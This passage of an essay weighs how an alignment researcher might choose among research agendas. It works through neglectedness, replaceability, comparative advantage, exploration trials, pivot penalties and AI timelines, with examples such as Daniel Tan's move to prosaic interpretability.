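Defining an agenda narrowly can make it look more neglected than it is. If agenda A is divided into ten specialities of 20 people each, every speciality has a tenth of the staff, but solving one also does only part of the good. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to assess importance and neglectedness for exactly the same problem. Many engineers who have never heard of a given alignment agenda may also be making progress on it because their customers want models that follow instructions. 80,000 Hours leaves people who contribute unintentionally out of the headcount and instead lowers its estimate of tractability, because doubling the deliberate effort will achieve less if others have already tried the promising ideas.

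The value of joining an agenda also depends on how many people will join it later. Cotton-Barratt's model takes the logarithm of total effort, and for alignment the relevant total is presumably all the effort made by the time dangerous systems arrive. Suppose 180 people are about to join B whatever she does. Her work is then part of an effort by 200 people, and the value of joining B falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002, a fifth of the value of joining A. So a small agenda isn't neglected if many people are about to join it. Her estimate should be higher if her early work would attract the 180 or show them which approaches to avoid.

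The formula is least reliable for very small agendas, which it favours most. The largest agendas in Arb Research's review have more than 160 times as many people as the smallest, so a place on one of the smallest would score that much higher for neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt says the theory behind his law breaks down at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher than logarithmic. Returns can also be zero at first. His earlier essay describes a task with a long predictable part, which takes at least that much effort however lucky people are with the rest. An agenda that needs a large software system before its first experiment is a task of this kind.

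Teams have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a project would add 0.005 to the chance of a good outcome, but needs five people. The first to join adds nothing alone, and the fifth adds the full 0.005. Each of the five could truthfully claim that the project would have failed without her, and their claims would add up to five times what the project achieved. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends treating people whose actions depend on each other in this way as a single agent. If the four others would each have added 0.0001 elsewhere, recruiting them gives up 0.0004 and leaves a gain of 0.0046. A founder who thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of recruiting them should then value the attempt at 0.3 × 0.0046, or about 0.0014, minus what she would have added by doing something else. This is much more than a typical place on A or B, so for someone who can assemble a team, that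 ability may matter more than her choice of agenda.

80,000 Hours thinks that returns to work on a whole problem usually diminish, and isn't sure that they increase even at very small scales. It thinks increasing returns are more likely inside organisations.

### If someone else would have done the work

A new researcher adds one person to an agenda only if nobody else would have filled her job. This is called replaceability, and 80,000 Hours used to emphasize it. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Most of those patients would have lived without her, because another surgeon would have had the job.

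80,000 Hours' 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* partly retracted the argument. The argument shows that a person's true impact is smaller than her direct impact, but not how much smaller. Without her, the employer might not find anyone else at the same salary. She is probably better than the runner-up, and organisations that find hiring hard often report a big gap. If she takes the job, the runner-up does something else, which may be nearly as useful.

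These three points fit into one formula. Let *a* be what she would achieve in the job, *b* what the runner-up would achieve in it, *c* what the runner-up achieves elsewhere if she takes it, and *r* the chance that the employer would have hired the runner-up. What she adds is then

*a* − *r*(*b* − *c*)

Suppose a researcher would achieve 10 units in a job. The runner-up would achieve 8 in the same job or 5 on another agenda, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the employer would hire him if she turned it down. By taking the job, she adds 7.9 units. The crude argument, which only compares her with the runner-up in that job, gives 2. If he would leave alignment when she takes the job, and so contribute nothing to it, she adds 4.4. In each case, she should still subtract what she would have achieved in her next-best job.

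80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes presented the crude version, and feared that it had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. For an alignment researcher, *r* depends on where she works. A large company with hundreds of applicants will nearly always fill the post. A three-person team may well stay at three if it loses the one candidate who understands its mathematics. An independent researcher isn't hired ahead of a runner-up, but her grant might have funded somebody else.

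### A published attempt to value a career

A table posted on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the expected value of a career in AI safety with that of an ordinary academic career, under different beliefs about AI and the future. The original calculation started with a 10 per cent chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster, in scenarios where their work could plausibly matter, and divided it by the expected number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, each would get credit for a 0.01 per cent chance of averting the disaster.

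A commenter objected that this was the average contribution, not the marginal one. A field of 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, so the last 500 add less than the first. For example, if the probability of success grows logarithmically from zero at 10 researchers to 10 per cent at 1,000, the next person adds about 0.00002 to it, a fifth of the average. The poster accepted the criticism and added a correction based on how much the field would lose if it halved in size.

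The poster concluded that the career looked hugely valuable unless someone held a rather specific set of confident beliefs, such as that extinction was nearly certain whatever anyone did. A fivefold correction hardly changes this conclusion, because most of the value comes from the enormous number of people who might live in the future. That number multiplies the value of every alignment agenda equally, so the table may help someone decide whether to enter alignment, but not whether to choose A or B. Another commenter pointed out, and the poster agreed, that it also doesn't show that alignment is better than other work on the long-term future. 80,000 Hours also converts its scores into estimates of one extra person's effect, but it asks readers not to put weight on those estimates and to use the scores only for comparisons.

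### Why the top option is usually overrated

A researcher who estimates the value of many agendas and picks the highest will tend to pick one she has overestimated, even if her errors are as often too low as too high. If ten agendas are equally good and her estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the one she ranks highest will usually look nearly three times as good as it is. Comparing more agendas makes the overestimate larger.

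She can correct for it by pulling each estimate towards what she would have expected before looking at the details. Similarly, 80,000 Hours starts by assuming that a solution to a problem isn't very effective, then adjusts according to the strength of the evidence. If agendas differ about as much as her estimates differ from the truth, an estimated fourfold lead should count as roughly twofold. B's twofold lead over A should count as about 1.4, so a modest advantage in fit would be enough to make A the better choice.

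B probably needs a larger correction than A. A group of 20 has published less than a group of 200 and attracted fewer critics, so her estimates of its *w* and *k* are more likely to be badly wrong. The agendas that score best on neglectedness are generally the ones she knows least about. This is a reason to learn more about B before joining it, not to rule it out.

### Ada and Ben

Two researchers who share an aim can also ask how to divide the work between them. Ada can produce six empirical results a year or three theoretical ones. Ben can produce four empirical results or one theoretical one. Ada is better at both, so comparing their output in each kind of work doesn't settle who should do which.

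Ada gives up two empirical results for every theoretical result she produces, and Ben gives up four. Ada therefore has a comparative advantage in theory, and Ben has one in empirical work, although he is worse at it than she is. Whether Ada should do theory still depends on *v*, the number of empirical results that one theoretical result is worth. The table gives the total value of each arrangement, measured in empirical results.

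| | *v* = 1 | *v* = 3 | *v* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do empirical work | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Ada does theory, Ben empirical work | 7 | **13** | 19 |
| Both do theory | 4 | 12 | **20** |
| Ada does empirical work, Ben theory | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Ada should do theory if 3*v* is more than 6, which means *v* is more than 2. Ben should do theory if *v* is more than 4. So they should split the work only when a theoretical result is worth between two and four empirical ones. Below that range both should do empirical work, and above it both should do theory. The same arithmetic works if Ben is an AI system, but his numbers may change every few months.

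If *v* is fixed, Ada and Ben can each choose correctly without knowing anything about the other, by comparing *v* with the number of empirical results they would give up for each theoretical one. They need to consider each other when the value of a result depends on how many people are already producing results of that kind. Suppose there is exactly one theoretical post and one empirical post. If Ada takes the theoretical post and Ben the empirical one, their combined work is worth 3*v* + 4. The reverse is worth 6 + *v*, so Ada should take the theoretical post whenever *v* is more than 1. If *v* is 1.5, she should do theory worth 4.5 even though her empirical work would be worth 6, because Ben would otherwise have to do the theory, and his would be worth only 1.5, compared with 4 for his empirical work.

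80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* makes the same point with two people, Carlie and Dave. Carlie would have 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would have 1 in research and 4 in outreach. With unlimited posts, both should do outreach. If the second person in either role adds nothing, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 units, compared with 6 if they swapped roles. Dave should then do research even though Carlie is better at it and he is better at outreach.

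### Working within a community

In the early days of 80,000 Hours, for example, Benjamin Todd and a man called Matt were each considering whether to run the organisation or "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. The organisation needed one chief executive and somebody to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, even though he might have had more impact by earning to give if he had considered only himself.

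80,000 Hours calls that second way of thinking "single-player" because it treats everyone else's choices as fixed. It recommends that people in a community with shared aims list the best opportunities open to the whole group, work out roughly who should take which, and then consider how their own choice could move the group closer to that arrangement. One consequence is that more people should specialise. Someone working alone has good reason to stay flexible and fill whatever gap appears, but if everyone in a community does this, nobody knows any subject deeply.

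This only works if other people respond. If Dave is going to do outreach whatever happens, Carlie's outreach adds nothing and she should do research, where she adds 2. 80,000 Hours thinks responsiveness depends on whether people know what the community needs, whether they act on it, and whether they agree about what is best. Alignment researchers disagree about what is best. A theorist who thinks empirical work on current models is irrelevant won't fill a gap Ada has left there.

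*Comparative advantage in the talent market* argues that people should be willing to work in areas they don't find compelling if their comparative advantage lies there, since everyone's priorities would then be better staffed. 80,000 Hours makes a milder version of this argument. If a researcher rates one option at 10 and another at 11, and her colleagues rate the first at 30 and the second at 10, it suggests that she should usually take the first, partly because her colleagues may be right and partly because they are likely to return the favour. That seems sensible when she gives up only one point in eleven by her own ratings. It seems less sensible when she thinks her colleagues' preferred agenda has almost no chance of mattering, because the favour she got in return would have to be very large to make up for several years of her career.

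*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is sceptical of comparative advantage as career advice. People who apply the idea tend to think about what they can supply and forget about demand. It applies cleanly when two friends are the only candidates for the same two jobs, which rarely happens. In the author's experience, the theory misleads people more often than it helps them.

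80,000 Hours is nearly as cautious. It advises people to rank their options as if everyone else's choices were fixed, then adjust the ranking as far as they have evidence about others. A candidate can get some of that evidence by asking the person who is hiring how much better she is than the next-best applicant, and what the other applicants will do if they don't get the job. These are the quantities in the replaceability formula, so for someone with a particular offer, comparative advantage and replaceability are nearly the same.

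### Rare combinations of skills

A researcher can also look for work that few other people could do, an idea Wentworth discusses in *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019). It is much easier to reach a point where nobody is better at both statistics and gerontology (the study of ageing) than to become the world's best at either, which is very hard. Economists would say that someone who reaches that point is on the Pareto frontier for the two skills, since anyone better than her at one is worse at the other.

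The frontier has room for many people because specialities can be combined in so many ways. With 100 specialities, only 100 people can be the best at a single one, but there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Wentworth's looser figures are 10,000 pairs and a million sets of three. He adds two conditions. First, nobody else can have nearly the same mix of skills. If a researcher combines statistics and gerontology, and somebody else is slightly better at statistics and slightly worse at gerontology, there are few problems for which she is the best choice. Second, there must be useful problems that call for the combination, and he thinks there are none for table tennis and sprinting.

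Someone in the top 1 per cent for each of two unrelated skills is one in 10,000, but most useful skills are related, so such people are more common than that. A good gerontologist, for example, probably knows some statistics already. The advantage can also disappear once people notice it. One commenter on Wentworth's example suggested that training programmes might start requiring statistics, and soon every gerontologist would have both skills. Another observed that if only a few experts have each combination, someone who needs that combination may have trouble finding one.

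Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, commented that he is far from the best YouTuber and far from the best-informed person on AI safety, but is probably the best AI safety YouTuber. He wasn't really on the frontier of those two skills, because he could name several people who were better than him at both the subject and public speaking, but they were busy with other things. His case illustrates comparative advantage, since a person doesn't have to be the best in the world at a problem if everyone better has something more important to do.

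Greg Lewis, who studied the impact of doctors for 80,000 Hours, concluded that medicine wasn't where he could do the most good. He moved into research on biological risks, partly because he was already a qualified doctor, which was unusual among researchers concerned with global catastrophes. In alignment, Byrnes's agenda is an obvious fit for people with a similar combination of skills, since it requires following both neuroscience and reinforcement learning. Someone working on infra-Bayesianism would probably gain less from a second speciality than from more depth in their first.

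A combination of skills is most valuable when one person needs to have both. A theorist who needs a prototype can find an engineer, as AE Studio's partners do, and the two should then divide the work as Ada and Ben would. But two specialists who don't understand each other's fields may never notice that an idea from neuroscience applies to a training method.

### Abilities, practice and motivation

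All these models take a person's abilities as known. In practice she estimates them by comparing herself with the people around her, who may be unusual. 80,000 Hours sees this mislead people in both directions. Someone who is analytical by ordinary standards assumes she should do research, although the community is full of analytical people. Someone whose friends are exceptionally good at a skill concludes that she has no advantage in it, although the skill may be rare in the wider community. Comparative advantage is harder to judge than personal fit, because she needs to know how good other people are at their alternatives as well as how good she is at hers.

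Skills also change with practice. Suppose Ben does theory for four years and gets 20 per cent better each year. His output rises from one theoretical result a year to about two. If he could still produce four empirical results a year, he now gives up about two of them for each theoretical result, the same as Ada did at the start. If they had divided the work using the original numbers, Ada would have got the practice in theory and Ben would never have found this out. A comparative advantage can therefore depend largely on who happened to start first. This matters most for junior researchers, because their present output is weak evidence of what they could do after a few years with a good mentor.

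Motivation affects the numbers in a similar way. 80,000 Hours says that someone who enters an area she finds totally demotivating will have almost no impact, and that people with good fit are more likely to stay. If Ada is bored by theory and produces one and a half results a year instead of three, she gives up four empirical results for each theoretical one, as Ben does, and no longer has a comparative advantage in theory. The calculation should treat her boredom as part of her productivity, not as a weakness she ought to overcome for the sake of the better arrangement. Her boredom may still be temporary, since people often come to like work once they are good at it.

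Finally, nobody assigns the roles. Ada and Ben can talk to each other, but the researchers on A and B mostly can't arrange who will move, and many of them read the same advice. If 100 of the 200 people on A calculate that B is worth twice as much and all switch, A has 100 researchers and B has 120. A typical place is then worth 0.0002 on A and about 0.00003 on B, even though each person calculated correctly from the numbers available at the time. The calculation is safest to rely on for someone who moves before many others have heard that an agenda is neglected, or who fits it well enough that she would still want to work on it after they arrive.

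## When to explore, commit and change direction

A researcher who wants to join a research agenda before it gets crowded has to judge it while people still know little about it. She can read its papers and talk to its researchers, but she will usually learn more by working on it for a while. That takes time away from the best agenda she already knows, and she has only a few productive years.

Suppose her present agenda yields 1 unit of progress a year. An alternative would yield 3 units a year with probability 0.25, and otherwise nothing. If she tries the alternative for half a year, she produces nothing in that time but finds out for certain which is the case. She then keeps the alternative if it is good and goes back to her old agenda if it isn't, so each remaining year is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1, or 1.5 units on average. With *T* years left, the trial is worth

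1.5 × (*T* − 0.5)

With five years left, that comes to 6.75 units, compared with 5 if she never tries the alternative. The two are equal with 1.5 years left, and with less time she should stay where she is.

If she moved to the alternative without a trial and stayed there for all five years, she could expect only 3.75 units. So an agenda can be worth trying even when joining it outright would be a mistake. An earlier trial is also worth more, because it leaves her more years to use the result.

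### Why real trials are less informative

A good agenda may produce nothing in half a year because the researcher was still learning its methods or picked a poor first project, and a bad one may produce an exciting result that later turns out to be wrong. Suppose the trial gives the right answer only 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the alternative is good. A promising result then raises the chance that the alternative is good from 25 to about 44 per cent. More than half of promising results are false alarms because bad alternatives are three times as common as good ones.

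The table shows how much this matters if she sticks with whatever she chooses after the trial.

| How often the trial gives the right answer | Value with five years left | Years left at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 6.75 | 1.5 |
| 90 per cent | 6.19 | 1.8 |
| 70 per cent | 5.06 | 4.5 |
| 60 per cent | 4.5 | never |

At 60 per cent, a promising result raises the chance to one in three, which makes the alternative only as good as her present agenda. The trial can't improve her choice, so it just takes up half a year of her time.

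If a newcomer tries an agenda and gets nowhere, the agenda may be bad, she may be bad at it, or she may not have worked on it long enough to tell. In alignment, the result can also go out of date as models improve. Nanda pointed out in his talk that researchers could only recently start to study how models behave when they recognise a test, because the models of a year earlier weren't capable enough. Someone who had tried this too early would have failed because of a limitation that soon went away.

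### Scientists who explored and then focused

In the example, the researcher explores first and commits afterwards. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues found a similar sequence in the careers of 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors. They looked for hot streaks, or bursts of high-impact work, and judged a scientific paper's impact by its citations over ten years. They sorted each scientist's papers into topics by shared references, then measured how widely the scientist's work ranged before and during the streak. For comparison, they repeated the measurements with the start of each streak placed at random.

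Scientists tended to work on an unusually wide range of topics before a hot streak and an unusually narrow range during it. A streak was 19.2 per cent more likely to begin than at baseline when scientists explored and then focused. It was less likely than at baseline when they explored without then focusing, or focused without exploring first. Scientists also tended to explore in small teams and focus in larger ones.

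Liu and colleagues describe the overall effect as modest and the evidence as correlational. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a scientist who happens on a good idea will drop other topics to pursue it. A researcher who has found nothing promising therefore can't expect to start a hot streak just by narrowing her interests.

The study is also a poor guide to how long an alignment researcher should explore. It covers only people with careers long enough to analyse, and its test of the sequence used two-year windows for scientists. Someone with five years left has time for only two of those. She might try several agendas for a few weeks each, but the study doesn't show whether such short trials have the same benefit.

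### What changing direction costs

In a 2025 *Nature* study of millions of papers and patents, Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved from their existing work. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. This decline, which the team called the "pivot penalty", was steep and nearly universal across science.

If such a penalty makes the researcher in the example a third less productive after moving, a good alternative yields 2 units a year instead of 3. With five years left, the trial is then worth about 5.6 units, which is still more than the 5 from staying, but it breaks even with 2.5 years left rather than 1.5.

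The pivot penalty may partly reflect which scientists switch topics. Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than others in their first 12 years, but more than others later on. They suggest that some early switchers move because their topic is dull or too difficult, in which case low productivity would lead to the switching rather than result from it. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an independent reviewer praised the data but thought the work had under-explored the benefits of pivoting, and that late rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the result.

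*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares biomedical researchers with themselves over time, which removes some of these differences between people. When researchers became one standard deviation more specialised, their citations per paper rose by about 25 per cent. The benefit shrank as their careers went on but never became a disadvantage.

Changing discipline puts people at a disadvantage even before they have much expertise or reputation to lose. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), applicants for doctorates were less likely to be admitted if they were changing field. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional research. A recommendation from someone who published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions, though the evidence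 is only suggestive. A physicist who wants to enter alignment might therefore look early for someone in the field who can vouch for her.

Scientists seem reluctant to change direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how they responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside money for particular topics, typically $2–3 million for each. Whether they applied depended much more on how close the topic was to their previous work than on how much money was available. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

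In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million before changing direction by 30 per cent, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provide. But scientists who won targeted grants did shift towards the grant's topic, compared with applicants whose equally good proposals went unfunded because of unrelated budget limits. The shift faded after four or five years.

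The $4 million figure probably doesn't apply to alignment. A biomedical scientist may have a laboratory and staff built around one topic, whereas someone who does interpretability on a laptop can change projects in a day. The figure also measures what scientists would want in return for switching topics, not how much worse their research would get.

The pivot penalty probably carries over to moves between agendas that share few skills. But these studies mostly measure impact by citations, while an alignment researcher wants to prevent a catastrophe. For her, a much better chance that the new agenda matters can make up for lost productivity.

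### When the whole field changes

Alignment methods change quickly, and skills can lose their value while a researcher is still using them. Something similar happened in machine learning after 2012, when large neural networks began to displace older statistical methods. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of the field's two main conferences in the preceding decade. They used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how similar each researcher's new papers were to her earlier ones.

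After the change, researchers whose work was 10 points more similar to their earlier papers published about 0.28 more papers a year, but their papers ranked 1.77 percentile points lower in citations. Topic popularity explained only about a fifth of the lower ranking. Researchers who had already published a lot were slower to change direction, which may have been reasonable, since they had the most output to lose.

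Timing matters for anyone with only a few years left to work. From 2013 to 2015, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work had almost no citation disadvantage, but the disadvantage grew over the following years. Someone who changed direction in 2013 and stopped working three years later would have had most of the drawbacks of changing and little of the benefit. When Bao and colleagues multiplied each researcher's number of papers by their citation rank, the total was still higher for people who stayed closer to their earlier work.

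They don't claim to have shown that persistence caused either effect. In a separate comparison of 926 matched pairs, the more persistent researchers again published more, but the difference in citations was only about one percentile point and wasn't statistically significant. Of these studies, this one is still the most relevant to alignment, and it gives only weak support to the idea that researchers in a fast-moving field do better if they keep changing direction.

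### From mechanistic to prosaic interpretability

*Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024) shows how hard a trial can be to interpret. In it, Daniel Tan explained why he was leaving mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from the components inside it, after spending six months trying to make progress on it.

He had started out enthusiastic about sparse feature circuits, a method that describes a model's computation as links between the features that sparse autoencoders find. He was convinced that researchers would finally understand language models from end to end. At a hackathon, he built a tool for visualising these circuits, then he helped extend the method in the training phase of Nanda's MATS programme. The results were mediocre, and he began to suspect that existing autoencoders weren't good enough to reveal anything useful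 about circuits. He also looked for the circuits that make Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, refuse requests, and found little of interest.

Some of Tan's reasons for leaving were about the field. Researchers couldn't agree on what a feature was, and he thought that if the approach worked well, they would already have mapped many interesting circuits in mid-sized open models. Companies were also adding tools and other software around their models, so a single network was becoming a smaller part of the systems people used. He cared most about models' beliefs and goals, and the low-level work seemed too far from those questions.

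Other reasons were personal. He thought he had lacked good mentors and collaborators, managed himself poorly and had mediocre research taste. The biggest problem was motivation, because he didn't enjoy working on the basic methods. He couldn't tell from six months of disappointing results how much each of these had contributed. Someone who had a good mentor and enjoyed the mathematics could have got much better results in that time and been right to stay.

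Tan wanted instead to understand models through experiments, without relying on an existing theory of how they work, and he coined the name "prosaic interpretability" for this approach. His main example was Owain Evans's research, including the "reversal curse", a finding that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. Tan compared mechanistic interpretability to curing diseases by understanding every gene, and prosaic interpretability to testing treatments to see what helps. He noted that people practised inoculation long before anyone had a theory of germs.

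In the comments, one reader objected that Evans's papers weren't really interpretability, since they describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs and training but reveal little about its internals. Tan agreed he had been wrong to define the approach by model internals, but wanted to keep the word "interpretability" because the goals were similar. Another reader worried that naming the area might lead people to work where it is easy to look instead of searching for the most effective approach.

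A reader who was staying in mechanistic interpretability said he could never feel at ease with AI systems unless people understood them more deeply than Tan was proposing. He also thought the two approaches could help each other, because what researchers know about how networks recall facts seems to explain most of the reversal curse. Tan agreed with another reader that the crux was how soon powerful AI would arrive. Logan Riggs, another researcher, had told Tan that more capable AI would make ambitious interpretability possible in time, which Tan thought was very optimistic.

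One reader argued that mechanistic interpretability should remain an important part of the field's portfolio. Tan was glad for people to continue automating it, but thought that anyone not already heavily invested in the approach probably shouldn't invest more. These positions are compatible because Tan was addressing whether more people should commit to the approach, not whether the field should keep it.

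Tan felt conflicted about leaving just as start-ups were preparing to turn interpretability into products and some long-standing critics were softening. He had also gained fewer transferable skills than he would have liked. He had learned not to fool himself and to get quickly to a first result he could share, but he had learned little about training or evaluating language models, or about writing code for large experiments.

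In January 2025 he joined Evans's group through MATS. The following month, he was a lead author on the group's paper reporting emergent misalignment. The move gave him both an experienced mentor and a new agenda, so it's impossible to tell from his case which made the difference. By the end of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also turned away from complete reverse-engineering. This gives his view of the field some support, but it isn't independent evidence, because he had trained under the team's leader.

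### How research taste affects a trial

A researcher with good taste learns more from a trial, because she picks a fair first project and can tell a method that is failing from one that needs another month. In the table above, raising the accuracy of the trial from 70 to 90 per cent adds about 1.1 units, which is more than a year's work on the known agenda produces.

She may therefore do better to improve her taste before she explores. Suppose a year of ordinary work on her present agenda would raise her accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent. If she waits, she produces 1 unit in that year and can expect about 4.8 from the trial and the years after it, for a total of about 5.8. If she runs the trial immediately, she can expect 5.06. The benefit of waiting depends on her taste carrying over to the new agenda, which is more likely if the two agendas use similar methods.

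Researchers can learn only some of their taste from papers, because much of it is left out. After a short time with Evans, Tan concluded that the group's work required rough, probably somewhat wrong theories about how models behave, which pointed to interesting experiments. He thought most people doing empirical alignment research, including Perez's team, had similar theories but rarely published them because they are harder to defend than experimental results. Newcomers mostly have to learn these theories by working with people who have them.

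A researcher can test part of her research taste by writing down what she expects before each experiment. Perez's one-day experiments are useful for this because they give her many predictions to check. She needs a fair number because someone who guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no questions will get at least 14 right about one time in 17. Comparing her predictions with a mentor's on the same experiments would show whether she is improving or the experiments are just easy to predict.

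A researcher's judgement of which questions matter is hard to test, because it may take years to find out whether she was right. A topic's popularity isn't an obvious substitute for that judgement. Liu and colleagues found that the topic scientists pursued during a hot streak was less likely to be the most popular, most cited or most recently explored of their earlier topics.

### Deciding when to stop

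So far, the researcher has stuck with whatever she chose after the trial. Suppose instead that a promising trial commits her to only another half-year, after which she knows for certain whether the alternative is good and goes back if it isn't. If the trial is right 70 per cent of the time, the plan is now worth 5.96 units instead of 5.06. Exploring was barely better than staying put before, so almost all of its advantage now comes from her willingness to go back.

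A researcher can leave an agenda more easily if she decides at the start when to review it and what would make her leave. By the review date, she will have colleagues, half-finished work and perhaps a reputation tied to it. Bao and colleagues found that researchers who had been more productive the year before moved less from their earlier work. People whose work is going well are probably also the least likely to ask whether it still matters.

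The conditions should include a result that would end the work. Google DeepMind's proxy tasks come close, because researchers can name in advance the task their method has to help with and the simpler method it has to beat. Tan's complaint that nobody had mapped many circuits in mid-sized models is also specific enough to serve as a condition, but he published it only after his trial. If he had published it six months earlier, other researchers could have told him whether they thought it was fair.

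Outside review helps when a researcher can no longer judge her own agenda. Tan thought that people in mechanistic interpretability tended to drift towards esoteric problems that made sense only within their own methods, and recommended talking to people who didn't work on interpretability. Perez's habit of sending early results to people outside his company serves a similar purpose. Reviewers who work on the same agenda know it best, but they have the most to lose if they decide it has failed.

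A strict rule will end some good work. In the example, three in ten good alternatives fail the first trial, and a rule that required quick results would probably have ended work that started slowly, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A researcher can reduce this loss by also writing down what would make her return to a direction she has dropped. Tan didn't rule out returning to mechanistic interpretability, and named some developments that would excite him, such as autoencoders that yield clear circuits or models trained to be interpretable from the start. Checking for such developments takes much less time than running another trial.

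## How timelines and automated research change the choice

Some agendas can't produce useful results in half a year, however good they are. A new branch of mathematics might take five years to produce anything an engineer can use, and dangerous AI may arrive before then. So a researcher has to weigh how much an agenda would achieve against the chance that its results come too late.

Suppose a researcher is choosing between an agenda that yields 1 unit of progress after a year and one that yields 4 units after five years. She is 95 per cent sure that she has at least a year, so the expected progress from the one-year agenda is 0.95 units. If *p* is the chance that she has more than five years, the expected progress from the five-year agenda is 4*p* units. The five-year agenda is better if *p* is above 0.95 ÷ 4, or about 24 per cent.

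This assumes that she can collect the 1 unit only once. If she could repeat it every year, she would have 5 units after five years, when the slow agenda delivered 4, and the slow agenda would be the worse choice even if she were certain to have the time. So a slow agenda is the better choice only if it achieves more per year of work or if most of the delay is waiting. For example, if she spends a year training students who take another four years to become productive, she can do other research during those four years.

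### Current forecasts

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, compares several forecasts of when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts an early date, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, predicts a later one.

| Forecaster | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
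| Kokotajlo | AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

The forecasts by Kokotajlo and Ord were current in March 2026. Ord doesn't date Erdil's, but he calls it 20 years away, which suggests Erdil made it in 2025. The three forecasts are about different events, which explains only part of the gap between the medians. In 2023, Kokotajlo and Erdil also had very different medians for the same event, the year in which AI could replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Since then Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier.

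The five-year agenda is the better choice even under Kokotajlo's forecast. He gives a 37 per cent chance that AI of this kind will arrive after the next US presidential term, which ends in January 2033, so the agenda is worth at least 1.5 units. Ord puts the chance of having more than five years at about 80 per cent, which makes the agenda worth 3.2 units.

The one-year agenda is the better choice only if she is confident that AI will come soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sounded that confident in early 2025, when he wrote that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. If she sees only a 5 per cent chance of having more than five years, the slow agenda is worth 0.2 units. Her median matters less than how much probability she puts on late dates, so two researchers whose median is 2030 can sensibly choose different agendas.

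### The case for betting on short timelines

The calculation so far values a unit of progress equally whenever AI arrives. People who want to act as if timelines were short reject this assumption. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, only people already in the field or about to join it can help. By 2040, many more people will have had time to help, and they will know more about the systems they have to make safe. The risk may also be higher if dangerous AI arrives early, because governments and companies will have had less time to prepare.

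Suppose a unit of progress counts twice as much if AI arrives within five years. This raises the value of the one-year agenda, which produces results in time for most of those early arrivals, but not the value of the five-year agenda. The five-year agenda is now the better choice only if *p* is above 38 per cent. If early progress counts three times as much, the threshold is about 48 per cent. Kokotajlo's forecast puts *p* between 37 and 50 per cent, so for someone who shares it, the choice depends on how much extra weight she gives to early progress.

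*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, argues that the extra weight given to short timelines should be smaller than people often assume. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that preventing an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very early transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Leaving aside how likely each case is, someone focused only on preventing takeover should therefore favour the 2027 case if she can reduce the risk by at least that much more there.

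They think this is plausible for experienced researchers who can start immediately. For funders, they think the 2035 case probably offers more, because spending large sums well takes time. A newcomer who needs two years of training is in a position closer to the funder's, since she could do little before the end of 2027. The percentages are based on the researchers' own guesses about politics and power, and they say they are less confident than usual in this note's methods.

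### Ord on when to do the work

The argument for short timelines relies partly on people being able to do the remaining work later. Ord's July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explains when this is true. He described people as nearsighted, because they see distant threats less clearly than close ones. A researcher who works on a distant threat early may pick the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway with better tools. He thought this could make specific research in 2014 worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

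He also gave four reasons to do some work early:

- Correcting a mistaken direction helps more the sooner it happens.
- People who learn a skill early have longer to use it.
- Recruiting and fundraising can grow exponentially for a while, so an early hour might produce a hundred later ones.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

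Ord was least certain about the last of these, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research would have to begin. He recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away.

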